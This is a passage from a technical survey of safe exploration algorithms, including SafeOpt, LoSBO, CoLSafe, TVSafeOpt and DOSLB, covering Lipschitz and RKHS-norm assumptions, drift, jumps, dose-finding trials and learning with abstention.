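An interval can fail without leading to an unsafe trial, so the researchers also ran SafeOpt itself. Across 100 functions, an average of about 4% of runs included a violation. On the worst function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs did.

Their remedy is Real-β-SafeOpt, which is SafeOpt with a valid multiplier that a computer can easily evaluate. If λ is the noise variance in the model, with λ at most 1, the multiplier is

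β_t = B + (R/√λ)·√(log det(I + K_t/λ) + 2 log(1/δ)),

where R is the noise scale and K_t is the table of kernel values k(a, a′) for all pairs of actions tried so far. Half the log-determinant is the information that these particular trials provide. It replaces γ_t, the most that *any* t trials could provide. In the SafeOpt example with a norm bound of 1 and γ_T = 20, the usual formula gave 4.6. If the learner has made 100 trials, all of the same action, this formula with λ = 1 gives 2.9.

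The table shows results for the 100 functions, with 10,000 runs each. Performance is 100% if the recommended action is the best one and 0% if its value is only just acceptable.

| Version | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation (average) | Runs with a violation (worst function) | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, multiplier 2 | 2% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 89% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 3% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 89% |
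| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 | 68% | 0% | 0% | 77% |

When B was set to the true norm of 10, there were no violations in a million runs. With B = 2.5, the average violation rate was below the tolerated 1%, but the theorem's limit applies to every function, and the rate on the worst function was 13 times that limit. Choosing B too large is safe, but when B was only twice the true norm, more than two thirds of the runs made no progress.

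### Why a norm bound is hard to justify

These drawbacks might be acceptable if engineers knew roughly how large B should be. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the RKHS norm and found none that turns realistic knowledge about a system into a number. For many kernels, for example, the norm measures how much of the function consists of rapid oscillations, giving the fastest ones the most weight. This helps intuition, but nobody can use it to bound the norm of an unknown toxicity curve.

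A small change in a function can also cause a large change in its norm. Take the Gaussian kernel with length scale ℓ and a bump of height 1 with the shape exp(−a²/2s²). If s = 0.8ℓ, the bump's norm is 1.1 and its steepest slope is 0.76/ℓ. If s = 0.7ℓ, the slope rises only to 0.87/ℓ, but the norm is infinite. If someone slightly overestimates the length scale, there may therefore be no finite norm bound B, while a Lipschitz constant with a modest allowance would still be valid.

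Fiedler and colleagues also tested Real-β-SafeOpt with a length scale four times too long. They used Matérn kernels, for which a wrong length scale changes the function's norm but keeps it finite. The algorithm violated the constraint even though it was given the correct norm for the true length scale. They report a violation rate of 12.57% over all runs and 9.43% for the worst function. These figures cannot both be right, since an average cannot exceed the maximum, but both are far above 1%.

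Fiedler and colleagues conclude in their 2025 summary that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice when that safety depends on a bound on the smoothness constant.

### LoSBO

Fiedler and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm whose safety does not depend on B. They call it Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, or LoSBO. It needs a valid L and a number E that the size of the noise never exceeds. After trying action x and measuring harm y, it certifies every action x′ that satisfies

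y + E + L·d(x, x′) ≤ τ.

The measurement y is g(x) plus noise, so y + E is an upper bound on g(x), and the proof of the ordinary certification rule applies unchanged. The learner starts from a safe seed and tries only certified actions, so by induction every trial is safe. The argument involves no probability, so if its two assumptions hold, LoSBO never tries an unsafe action.

LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to choose among the certified actions. If the model is wrong, the learner may waste trials, but it cannot try anything unsafe. Users can therefore adjust the kernel and the multiplier freely, even during a run.

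On the 100 functions, LoSBO had no violations and a performance of 91%, better than every version in the table. Only about one run in 5,500 never got started. In further comparisons, LoSBO also did better than Real-β-SafeOpt on functions from a rougher kernel and when the model had the wrong length scale.

The interval widths given by the formulas may explain this. In these further comparisons, the noise was at most 0.01, the model's noise variance was 0.01 and B was 10. After one trial, Real-β-SafeOpt's interval at the tried action extends about 1.0 in each direction. Even if it spent all 20 rounds of a run on that action, the interval would extend about 0.23. LoSBO allowed only 0.02 for noise, so it treated a single measurement as nearly exact. The Gaussian process intervals are wider because they have to allow for anything a function with norm 10 could do.

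The value 0.02 is twice the largest possible noise, which Fiedler and colleagues recommend where false alarms are a serious problem. If an action's true harm is just below the limit, noise can push the measured harm above it and trigger an emergency stop. Doubling E keeps the measured harm below the limit as well as the true harm.

### What LoSBO still has to assume

LoSBO is as vulnerable to a wrong L as any other method that uses the certification rule. With L = 0.4, it could send the motor well past speed 2 on its first step. Fiedler and colleagues did not test this in their experiments, because they computed L from the true function on a fine grid and added 10%.

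The noise bound also makes the rule unusable in many dose trials. Suppose a doctor observes only whether a patient has a side effect, and τ = 0.33. If the patient stays well, y is 0, but the true toxicity of the dose could be anything up to 0.33. E must then be at least 0.33, and the rule certifies no new doses. If the noise follows a normal distribution, no finite E is valid. If E is set to three standard deviations, the chance that at least one measurement understates the harm by more than E is about 3% over 20 trials and 74% over 1,000.

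In such cases the learner can average repeated trials, as in the opening dose example. An upper bound computed from the average, combined with L, gives a certificate that holds with high probability and requires only the noise scale, not B. LoSBO does not average, so if E overstates the real noise, repeating a trial cannot remove the excess margin. For example, if the motor's measurements are never off by more than 0.02 but E is 0.05, LoSBO cannot get past speed 1.94, even if every measurement error is in its favor.

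There is also no proof that LoSBO finds a good action. SafeOpt's proof does not apply to LoSBO because it relies on the model's intervals and the certified set growing together. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some unusual cases, although they saw no such cases in their experiments.

LoSBO also inherits SafeOpt's need for a finite list of actions, which becomes impractical with more than about three settings. With ten settings and ten values for each, the list would have ten billion actions. The variant LoS-GP-UCB avoids the list. Each trial certifies a ball around the tried action with radius (τ − y − E)/L, so the certified set is a union of balls, one for each trial and one for each seed action. The algorithm runs a standard optimiser from several starting points in each ball to find the action with the highest upper bound on reward, then tries the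 best action found across all the balls.

LoS-GP-UCB drops SafeOpt's deliberate search for expanders. In one dimension, this made it perform slightly worse than LoSBO but still better than Real-β-SafeOpt. Fiedler and colleagues also ran it on standard test functions in two and six dimensions and on a simple bump in ten, where they compared it only with random search.

### Dropping L instead of B

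*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) removes the Lipschitz constant L from SafeOpt because in practice it was one more parameter to tune. This version certifies an action a whenever the model's own upper bound satisfies u(a) ≤ τ. To check whether a trial at x might enlarge the certified set, it adds an imaginary, noise-free measurement at x with the most favourable plausible result and recomputes the bounds. If the model would then certify a new action, x counts as an expander.

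In later work on several constraints, Berkenkamp and colleagues add that a kernel is easier to specify than a Lipschitz constant. They prove that the version without this constant is still safe with probability at least 1 − δ, but they could not easily show that it explores everything it can safely reach.

This proof still requires B. It also shows that a learner with a valid B has little need for a separate L, because B implies one. In the RKHS of a kernel k, the value of a function at an action is its inner product with the kernel centred there, g(a) = ⟨g, k(·, a)⟩. Subtracting the values at two actions and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

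|g(a) − g(a′)| = |⟨g, k(·, a) − k(·, a′)⟩| ≤ B·d_k(a, a′),

where

d_k(a, a′) = √(k(a, a) + k(a′, a′) − 2k(a, a′)).

So g is Lipschitz with constant B if distance is measured by d_k. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) builds SafeOpt's certified set directly on this inequality. It writes the distance as √(2(k(a, a) − k(a, a′))), which equals d_k when the kernel has the same variance at every action.

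For the Gaussian kernel, d_k is at most the ordinary distance divided by ℓ, which gives the earlier Lipschitz constant B/ℓ. Because d_k also never exceeds √2, the learner can certify somewhat more actions by using d_k directly than by using this Lipschitz constant. With B = 1, ℓ = 1 and a margin of 1, it can certify actions up to 1.18 away instead of 1. Dropping B and keeping L weakens the assumptions, since a valid L does not imply a valid B, but dropping L and keeping B does not.

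The version without L has nevertheless worked well on a real drone. Berkenkamp and colleagues used it to choose two parameters of a position controller from a range that included values certain to cause a crash. None of the settings it tried in 30 test flights fell below the required performance. It used a constant multiplier of 2, which they say roughly limits the probability of failure in each trial, not over the whole run. Even if the model is right, an action whose upper bound equals the limit has about a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. Thirty such independent trials would include at least one violation about half the time. Most trials are further inside the certified set, so the real risk is lower, but a single run without violations cannot show how much lower.

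Fiedler and colleagues take the practical successes and the violation rates they found to mean that SafeOpt-type algorithms, as people use them, are cautious but do not enforce hard limits. That seems right, and caution may be enough for a drone in a padded room.

### Estimating the norm from data

If nobody can state B in advance, a learner might try to estimate it. Exact measurements give a lower bound. If K is the matrix of kernel values between the tried actions and y is the vector of their measured values, the squared norm is at least yᵀK⁻¹y. For two actions with correlation 0.5, the values 1 and 1 give a norm of at least 1.15, and the values 1 and −1 give at least 2. As with L, the measurements give no upper bound, because adding a function that is zero at every tried action can make the norm arbitrarily large.

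*Safe Exploration in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the norm from data, with a statistical guarantee. Any such guarantee requires an assumption about which functions are likely, because functions of enormous norm can fit the measurements equally well. This assumption may be more reasonable than a guessed B, but a user has to defend it in the same way.

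The paper on noise models by Tokmak and colleagues assumes the norm is known and estimates a bound on the noise instead. The noise need not be bounded, and it may vary with the action, but the user must be able to sample from its distribution. In each round, the algorithm draws a batch of samples and uses the largest as its bound. For a single function, about 510 samples in the first round and 1,100 in the twentieth are enough to be 99% confident that, in every round, the real noise exceeds its bound with probability at most 1%.

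That 1% applies to each round separately. Over 20 rounds, the chance that the noise exceeds its bound at least once can reach 18%, so a user who wants a guarantee for the whole run needs a much lower limit per round. Sampling works here because one can often study the noise without risk, for example by repeating a safe action, whereas one can't study the response at an untried action without risk.

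### Cheaper estimates from L alone

Researchers have also returned to L to save computing time. The computing time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of observations, which is a problem for a small robot. *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm* (Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2023) keeps the structure of SafeOpt but replaces the Gaussian process with a local average, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. To estimate harm at an action, the paper's algorithm, CoLSafe, averages the outcomes of all trials within a chosen distance λ, possibly with more weight on the closer ones.

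The estimate can be wrong for two reasons. Harm at a neighbouring action may differ by up to Lλ, and the outcomes are noisy. If κ is the total weight of the nearby trials and exceeds 1, the error is at most

Lλ + 2σ·√(log(√(1 + κ)/δ)/κ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. With L = 1, λ = 0.05, σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, a thousand nearby trials of full weight give an error of at most 0.14, of which 0.05 comes from distance and the rest from noise. More trials reduce only the noise.

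This method uses L twice, once to bound the error of the average and again to certify new actions from it. An overstated L therefore makes the error interval too wide and the step to new actions too short. In the motor example, even with unlimited data and averages that happen to be exact, the learner stops at speed 1.9 with L = 1 and at 1.5 with L = 5. An understated L makes the interval too narrow and the step too long. Baumann and colleagues suggest that one can approximate L from data, but for a hard limit this approach faces the problem of the hidden resonance.

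On a simulated seven-joint robot arm, CoLSafe explored about as much of the safe region in 410 episodes as SafeOpt did, with far less computation. But the proof of the error bound covers only one action in one round, and a safety guarantee needs the bound to hold for every action and round at once.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) closes this gap by dividing δ among all locations and using an inequality that holds in every round. It also extends the method to a learner that moves through a landscape, such as a rover on Mars. A bandit learner can try any certified action immediately, but a rover can use a safe location only if a safe path leads there and back. The paper's algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, certifies only safe locations that have such a path.

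The rover moves on a fixed grid, so it can keep a running total for each cell and, after a new measurement, update only the cells within distance λ. The time per update stays constant however much data the rover has collected, but the rover needs more measurements than it would with a Gaussian process. This makes sense when computing power is scarce and measurements are easy to take. It would be a poor choice for a clinical trial, where each observation requires another patient.

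In a test on real Martian terrain data, with slopes above 29° counted as unsafe, CoLSafe-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds with no violations, while a method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and had one violation. Murali and colleagues also report that CoLSafe-MDP certified 1,979 safe locations, compared with 674 for the other method. However, the grid had only 40 × 40 = 1,600 cells, so 1,979 cannot be a count of distinct cells.

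The guarantee assumes that L is known. For the Mars terrain, the researchers reused the value of 0.08 from their randomly generated test grids. With this value, the ground can't go from level to a 29° slope in fewer than seven cells. The paper reports no check that the slope around the crater changes this gradually.

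## What can still be guaranteed when responses jump, drift or turn back?

Some responses have no valid Lipschitz constant L because harm jumps or becomes infinitely steep at some action. Harm may also fall as the dose rises, or change from one month to the next. Each of these problems invalidates a different part of the safety argument.

### Responses steeper than any Lipschitz bound

The function g(a) = √a is infinitely steep at a = 0, so no Lipschitz constant is large enough for it. It is still Hölder continuous, meaning that it satisfies the condition that the previous section used for rougher rewards,

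|g(a) − g(a′)| ≤ L·d(a, a′)^α.

Here α = 1/2 and L = 1. The proof of the certification rule carries over unchanged. From an action x with upper bound u(x), the learner can certify every action within a distance of

(margin/L)^(1/α),

where the margin is τ − u(x). The table shows this distance for a margin of 0.1 and L = 1. The last column returns to the motor, whose vibration is 0.5a with a limit of 1, and counts the noise-free steps from speed 0 to within 0.01 of speed 2.

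| α | Certified step at margin 0.1 | Steps for the motor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 8 |
| 1/2 | 0.01 | about 390 |
| 1/4 | 0.0001 | about 5.3 million |

The motor's true response is the same straight line in every row. Only the assumption changes, and the learner has to allow for the worst curve the assumption permits. With α = 1/4, harm could rise by 0.1 within a distance of 0.0001. The guarantee still holds because the learner allows for such rises, but this means it hardly moves when α is small.

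A learner that risks only lost reward needs to know less in advance. *Dynamic Pricing in the Linear Valuation Model using Shape Constraints* (2025) assumes only Hölder continuity and fits an unknown distribution by isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls. The method has no tuning parameters, so the seller does not have to supply the Hölder exponent α, whereas a safe learner must because α determines the length of every step.

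### Jumps

*Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions* (2019) gives two examples of responses that jump. In a data centre close to saturation, a small change in a setting can make a large difference. A buyer who values an item at v buys it at any price up to v but not at a price slightly above v.

If harm can jump at an unknown dose, a learner cannot certify that any increase beyond the doses it has tried is safe, however small the increase. Suppose it has tried doses up to 0.5 and found a toxicity of 0.1 at all of them. Toxicity might be 0.1 at every dose, or it might be 0.1 up to dose 0.5 and 0.9 at every higher dose. Both curves fit the data equally well, so the learner cannot tell whether a dose just above 0.5 has a toxicity of 0.1 or 0.9.

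Every dose above 0.5, however close, is safe in A and unsafe in B, so the learner faces the Heaven or Hell problem there. Knowing that the curve never falls, or that it has at most one jump and is flat everywhere else, does not help, because this is true in both worlds.

A limit on the size of the jumps does help. If all upward jumps together add at most J, and harm otherwise rises at a rate of at most L, then x′ is safe whenever

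u(x) + J + L·d(x, x′) ≤ τ.

With a margin of 0.2, J = 0.05 and L = 1, the learner can move 0.15. For the step response in the opening section, J would have to be 0.7, which is more than the whole limit of 0.33, so the learner could certify nothing.

*Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions* handles jumps in reward by changing the benchmark used to measure regret. It compares the learner with the average reward over a small window of actions. This average changes gradually as the window moves, even if the reward itself jumps. Averaging harm in the same way would be dangerous. If toxicity is 0.9 in a fifth of the window and 0.1 in the rest, the average is 0.26, which is below the limit even though a fifth of the doses are far above it.

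### When only rises in harm have a limit

The proof of the certification rule uses only half of the Lipschitz condition when the learner moves upwards. It needs

g(a′) − g(a) ≤ L·(a′ − a) whenever a′ > a,

which limits how fast harm can rise with the action and lets it fall as suddenly as it likes. This condition is called one-sided Lipschitz.

Suppose the motor changes gear at speed 1.5. Its vibration at speed a is 0.5a below the gear change and 0.5a − 0.45 from there on, so it drops from 0.75 to 0.30. Because of this jump, no ordinary Lipschitz constant exists. With a one-sided bound of L = 1, the learner can still measure 0.7 at speed 1.4, certify speeds up to 1.7, measure 0.4 there and certify speeds up to 2.3. By continuing this way, it approaches speed 2.9, where vibration reaches the limit of 1, without exceeding that limit.

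Evidence now extends in one direction only. The vibration of 0.30 at speed 1.5 gives no bound for speed 1.49, where vibration is about 0.75. Potfer and Perchet make the same point about one-sided Lipschitz rewards, where an estimate at one action is informative only about actions further forward. A learner that starts at the lowest speed loses nothing by this, since it has already certified everything below it, but a learner with a seed in the middle of the range can never certify a lower speed. (If harm is also monotone, it never falls, and the one-sided condition is the same as the ordinary one.)

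Research on one-sided Lipschitz functions has mostly concerned rewards. For example, a seller's revenue from the buyer above rises with the price up to v, then drops to zero. In *Optimal No-Regret Learning for One-Sided Lipschitz Functions*, Duetting, Guruganesh and colleagues (2023) prove that total regret can be kept to order log log T, however many jumps the function has, and that no algorithm can improve on this order as T grows. For a million rounds, log log T is about 2.6. They apply the result to selling digital goods to several buyers and to finding the best contract that pays an agent a fixed share of the outcome.

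That rate cannot hold when outcomes are as noisy as in a dose trial, because every Lipschitz function is also one-sided Lipschitz, so Kleinberg's lower bound of T^(2/3) for noisy outcomes would apply. Other pricing results have rates closer to the ones in this literature. *Adaptive Discretization for Adversarial Lipschitz Bandits* (Podimata and Slivkins, 2020) applies a form of zooming to pricing without any smoothness assumption, even if an adversary chooses the rewards. *Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Heterogeneous Buyers* (2025) uses the one-sided property to do the same for a population with a limited number of buyer types. The ordinary zooming dimension can be 1 in this problem, but confidence intervals that account for the variance of the outcomes reduce the relevant dimension to 0.

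None of these results guarantees that a learner is safe. A learner can have low total regret and still have a few very bad rounds. A seller normally finds the highest acceptable price by going above it, which loses one sale, but searching for the highest safe dose in the same way would cause an overdose.

The bound may also apply in the wrong direction. Suppose the seller must keep its average revenue above some floor. If the price falls by 0.1, every earlier buyer still buys, so revenue drops by at most 0.1. But revenue can collapse when the price rises, so the seller can use evidence about one price to certify only lower prices.

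### Benefit or harm that turns back

In real trials, responses do not always rise with the dose. Chen and colleagues tested their algorithms on rates from a phase 2 trial of a drug for rheumatoid arthritis.

| Dose | 0 mg | 25 mg | 75 mg | 150 mg | 300 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who benefited | 36.0% | 34.0% | 46.9% | 46.5% | 53.7% |
| Patients with infections | 16.0% | 25.9% | 18.4% | 20.9% | 29.3% |

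Chen and colleagues assume these rates are the true ones and set a limit of 21% for infections. Under these assumptions, the doses of 25 mg and 300 mg are unsafe, and the best safe dose is 75 mg.

A learner that wrongly assumes benefit rises with dose will choose the highest safe dose, 150 mg. That dose helps 46.5% of patients, while the best dose, which lies inside the safe range rather than at its edge, helps 46.9%. The learner's certificates remain valid, and nobody receives a forbidden dose.

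Wrongly assuming that harm rises with dose also makes the safety certificates invalid. Once the learner has shown that 150 mg is safe, it uses monotonicity to certify every lower dose, including 25 mg, where the infection rate is almost five points above the limit. If the learner instead starts at 0 mg and relies on a valid Lipschitz bound, it never gives 25 mg, but it also never reaches 75 mg because the unsafe dose lies in between.

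The dips may be due to chance. With 50 patients per dose, the difference between 25.9% and 18.4% would have a standard error of about eight percentage points, larger than the difference itself. So the data are poor evidence that infections fall between 25 mg and 75 mg, but they are no evidence of monotonicity either. Chen and colleagues accept monotonicity as a model for a single drug but consider it inappropriate when a trial combines several.

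A learner can allow for limited dips in harm. If harm never falls by more than κ between a dose and any higher one, the learner can use evidence about dose b to certify all lower doses as long as u(b) + κ ≤ τ. In the table κ would be 0.075, so the learner could certify the doses below b only if b had an infection rate of at most 13.5%. No dose in the trial has a rate that low.

### Drift

So far, a certificate has stayed valid once the learner had it. If the response changes over time, certificates expire. Motors wear out, for example, so a bound on last month's vibration may be too low today.

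SafeOpt handles changing responses badly because it intersects each confidence interval with all earlier ones, so an outdated bound stays in force however much the response has changed. It also treats its seed as permanently safe. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) proposes TVSafeOpt, which modifies SafeOpt in three ways to handle changing responses.

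1. The kernel includes time, so recent outcomes count for more than old ones.
2. Before combining an old interval with a new one, the algorithm widens the old one on both sides by D, the most that harm can change in one round.
3. It certifies x′ only if u(x) + L·d(x, x′) + D ≤ τ for some x in the previous safe set.

Suppose the upper bound on a motor's vibration is 0.8 at some speed, the limit is 1, and the vibration can drift by up to D = 0.01 per round. Without new information, the bound rises by 0.01 per round, so after about 20 rounds that speed can no longer be certified as safe. With a Lipschitz constant of L = 1, the range of speeds certified around it shrinks by 0.01 in each direction per round. The safe set can become empty, and TVSafeOpt then stops, which is a solution only if stopping is safe.

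Drift also limits how accurately a learner can estimate an action's current harm. Suppose the learner gives every patient the same dose and averages the last n outcomes. With σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, noise can put the average off by about 1.63/√n. If toxicity has been rising by D per patient, the average also lags behind by about nD/2. For D = 0.001, the sum of the two errors is smallest at n = 138, where it is 0.21. More patients cannot reduce this minimum, because averaging over more of them means including older outcomes. The minimum is proportional to D^(1/3), so drift has to be eight times slower to halve it. A learner that keeps several doses certified has fewer recent outcomes for each, so its error is larger.

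Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action TVSafeOpt certifies is safe when certified. The guarantee requires valid values of L and D and a norm bound B for the function of action and time together. Their proof that the algorithm finds a good action covers only periods in which the response has stopped changing. Even then, the benchmark is the set reachable when the accuracy is ε plus the sum of all the allowances D. For the motor with ε = 0.1, this set ends at speed 1.8 if there is no drift and at 1.4 if the allowances add up to 0.2. An allowance of 0.001 in every round adds up to the motor's whole limit after 1,000 rounds, and the benchmark is then only the seed.

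In a simulation where the safe region moved back and forth, the seed sometimes became unsafe. Unlike SafeOpt, TVSafeOpt detected this, and its total regret was 77% lower.

In a second simulation, three compressors that wore out at different rates shared a changing demand for gas. TVSafeOpt's safe sets contained 74% fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's, but they also covered 40% less of the truly safe region, and TVSafeOpt's regret was 75% higher. Its safe sets still contained some unsafe settings, so the experiment supports the claim that the algorithm adapts to change but not that it is always safe. Because L and D are hard to estimate, Li and colleagues also describe a practical version that drops them and relies on the model's own bounds.

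An alternative is to use an ordinary safe learner and restart it from a backup controller when the data indicate a change. Li and colleagues object that the restart may not trigger reliably. Noise makes this a serious problem in trials. Detecting a rise of 0.1 in a dose's toxicity requires hundreds of patients on that dose, and if the dose started close to the limit, most of those patients receive it after it has become unsafe.

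### Accepting some violations

A learner that is allowed to exceed the limit occasionally needs neither a safe seed nor a bound on how much harm varies between actions. The method of Chen and colleagues from the opening section drops an action only once the lower bound on its harm exceeds τ, then plays the remaining action with the highest upper bound on benefit. It is called doubly optimistic because it is optimistic about both harm and benefit.

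The algorithm plays an unsafe action fewer times when the data reveal more easily that the action is bad. Over T rounds, it plays unsafe action k at most about (log T)/D_k times, where D_k is the larger of two measures of distance (Kullback–Leibler divergences). One compares the action's harm with the limit, and the other compares its benefit with that of the best safe action, if its benefit is lower.

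In the arthritis data, D_k is 0.019 for 300 mg and 0.034 for 25 mg. It is higher for 25 mg because that dose also does little good, so the learner can reject it for that reason. Over 50,000 patients, the bound allows about 570 patients at 300 mg and 320 at 25 mg, ignoring lower-order terms. Together, these patients would suffer about 60 more infections than the limit permits. In a trial of 200 patients, the bound for 300 mg is about 280, which is more than the number of patients, so it guarantees nothing.

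In a simulation with four actions and 50,000 rounds, the doubly optimistic method played the unsafe action about 550 times. Two methods that limit only average or expected harm played it at least 8,000 times.

Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, extend the idea to linear responses. They measure lost reward and excess harm separately:

E_T = Σ [f(a*) − f(a_t)]₊ and S_T = Σ [g(a_t) − τ]₊,

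where [z]₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A very safe round therefore cannot make up for an unsafe one. Their algorithm, DOSLB, chooses among all the possibly safe actions, meaning those that are safe under at least one choice of coefficients that fits the data.

No algorithm can keep both E_T and S_T small. Suppose benefit equals the dose, the harm limit is 0.25, and harm is proportional to dose with a slope of either 0.495 or 0.505. The highest safe dose is then about 0.505 in the first case and 0.495 in the second. If the learner gives more than 0.5, it exceeds the limit by at least 0.0025 in the second case. If it gives 0.5 or less, it loses about 0.005 of benefit in the first. It risks one of these errors every round until it can tell the slopes apart, which takes on the order of 10,000 rounds. If the slopes differ by only about 1/√T, it cannot tell them apart in T rounds, so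 E_T or S_T must reach order √T.

A stage-wise safe learner keeps S_T = 0 by giving up reward, which is why the √T term in Hutchinson and colleagues' regret bound remains even when the best direction is clearly better than the others. DOSLB allows some harm and loses less reward. Under mild conditions, its E_T is of order log² T and its S_T is of order √T, up to logarithms.

This is because the best action lies at a corner where several limits meet, and there are only finitely many corners. Suppose drug A has a known maximum dose and drug B an unknown one. DOSLB soon learns to give the full dose of A and as much of B as the limit allows. Only the exact limit on B remains uncertain, and that uncertainty shrinks like 1/√t.

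Chen and colleagues prove that from then on the reward is at least that of the best safe action. No other safe action has a reward that high, so DOSLB must either choose that action exactly or exceed the limit. It therefore tends to exceed the limit slightly in nearly every round. If violations smaller than some fixed ε don't count, the total is only of order log² T, and the algorithm does not need to know ε.

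DOSLB spends on the order of d²·log² T/Ξ² rounds on the wrong corner, where Ξ is the uncertainty below which it can no longer confuse a wrong corner with the right one. For two drugs, Ξ = 0.1 and T = 1,000,000, that is about 76,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors. *Constrained learning in the bandit setting* (Chen, 2024) extends the approach to generalized linear models, where a known curve converts a linear score into the average response.

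Chen and colleagues defend small violations on two grounds. First, a slightly larger drop in a liver-function score has practically the same effect on a patient, and engineers build safety factors into their components. Second, the limit applies to average harm, so some patients suffer side effects even at a permitted dose, and slightly exceeding the limit adds few more.

These are good arguments for the later rounds, when DOSLB is just above the limit. They do not cover the early rounds, when the learner can rule out almost no actions as unsafe and the excess can be large. SafeBAI-Monotonic also went over the limit, but never by more than ε_safe, while the doubly optimistic bounds cap only totals across rounds. Under DOSLB, only constraints known in advance, such as a maximum dose from animal studies, cap a single violation. The tradeoff is acceptable if the worst action within those constraints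 is one that a few patients could reasonably receive. The argument from liver scores also assumes that harm changes gradually around the limit, so it fails for a response that jumps there.

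## Can a learner stay safe when a single mistake can cost any amount?

A method that accepts violations is suitable only if the worst of them is tolerable. Liaw and Plaut instead study the case where one mistake can outweigh everything the learner gains afterwards. A self-driving car, for example, cannot make up for a deadly crash by driving well later. Their learner also has less control than those in earlier sections, because it cannot choose which dose or speed to try next. It faces situations one at a time and either acts or abstains in each.

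### Acting and abstaining

Suppose a hospital has a program that recommends a dose for each patient. The program works well for patients like those its developers studied, but nobody knows how well it works for others. For each new patient, the learner either follows the recommendation or abstains, in which case the patient receives standard care.

In the model, each patient is an input x, a list of n measurements drawn independently from a fixed but unknown distribution. Abstaining gives a reward of 0 and reveals nothing about what acting would have done. Acting gives r(x) plus noise, and Liaw and Plaut assume that

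- r(x) is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative,
- r is Lipschitz with constant L, using the ordinary distance ‖x − x′‖ between two inputs, and
- r(0) is positive, where the input 0 stands for the most familiar situation, here a typical patient.

Harm counts as negative reward, so there is no separate constraint function g. Regret compares the learner with one that knows r and acts only where r(x) is positive.

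Most bandit theory assumes that rewards are bounded, so a learner can make up for any single loss later. This model replaces that bound with a Lipschitz constant L. Since r(0), the reward for acting on the typical patient, is positive, r(x) is always above −L·‖x‖. Losses can therefore be arbitrarily large, but only far from the typical patient. With L = 1, the loss from acting is less than 2 at distance 2 and less than 1,000 at distance 1,000.

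### Two impossibility results

Liaw and Plaut prove that a learner must consider how unfamiliar an input is before acting on it. Suppose r(x) = 1 − L·‖x‖ and the learner always acts on the first input, x₁. Its regret in that round is at least L·‖x₁‖ − 1, so its expected regret is at least L times the average distance of an input from the origin, minus 1. For some distributions this average is infinite, so the expected regret is infinite after a single round.

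The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, is one example. About 5.7% of its inputs lie between 10 and 100 units from 0, about 0.57% between 100 and 1,000, and so on. Inputs in each range are ten times rarer than in the last, but the losses are ten times as large. With L = 1, each range adds about 1.5 to the expected loss, and there are infinitely many ranges, so the expected loss is infinite.

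The proof also covers learners that act on the first input with some fixed probability, or that abstain for a fixed number of rounds before acting. Standard bandit algorithms fail this way because they try every action at least once. The theorem does not apply if the average distance is finite, because the expected loss from one careless act is then finite too.

Caution also has limits. Suppose a run lasts T rounds and every input lies at distance T from 0. In world A, r(x) = 1 everywhere. In world B, r(x) = 1 − L·‖x‖, so acting on any of these inputs gives 1 − LT. Both worlds satisfy the assumptions, and each has probability 1/2.

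The learner sees the same thing in both worlds until it acts. If it ever acts, it has an even chance of being in world B and losing LT − 1, so its expected regret is at least (LT − 1)/2. If it never acts, it has an even chance of being in world A and missing a reward of 1 in every round, so its expected regret is T/2. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, the expected regret is about 500 or more either way, and it grows in proportion to T. The Heaven or Hell problem recurs here because the Lipschitz bound is too weak at this distance to rule out either world.

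### An algorithm that ignores distant inputs

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains on distant inputs and experiments on the rest. It must be given T, L and the noise scale σ.

1. It draws a ball of radius ln T around the input 0. This is the trusted region.
2. It divides the input space into cubes with sides of length w = T^(−1/(n+2)) and keeps the cubes that touch the ball.
3. If a new input falls outside these cubes, it abstains.
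4. If the input falls inside one of them, the algorithm looks up the number of times k it has acted in that cube and the average reward μ̂ it received there. It abstains if μ̂ + γ(k) + L·√n·w < 0.
5. Otherwise it acts and updates k and μ̂.

The confidence radius γ(k) allows for noise. It is infinite when k = 0 and shrinks roughly like 1/√k. The term L·√n·w allows for differences within a cube, whose longest diagonal is √n·w. Once the algorithm abandons a cube, it never returns to collect more data there.

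With one measurement and a million rounds, the trusted region extends 13.8 units in each direction and contains about 2,760 cells of width 0.01. Suppose L = σ = 1, with the usual constant for normal noise, and the averages happen to be exact. The algorithm then abandons a cell with a mean reward of −10 after 2 acts, for a total loss of 20. It abandons a cell with a mean of −1 after about 115 acts, for a loss of about 115, and one with a mean of −0.1 after about 13,800 acts, for a loss of about 1,380. The most harmful cells cause the smallest total losses because their losses stand out from the noise, so the algorithm abandons them sooner.

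A larger trusted region would miss fewer good inputs but risk a larger loss. With a radius of ln T, a single act can lose at most about L·ln T. For L = 1 and a million rounds, this is about 14, which is small compared with the maximum possible gain of a million. The radius also grows without limit as T increases, so the region eventually contains nearly all inputs from any fixed distribution.

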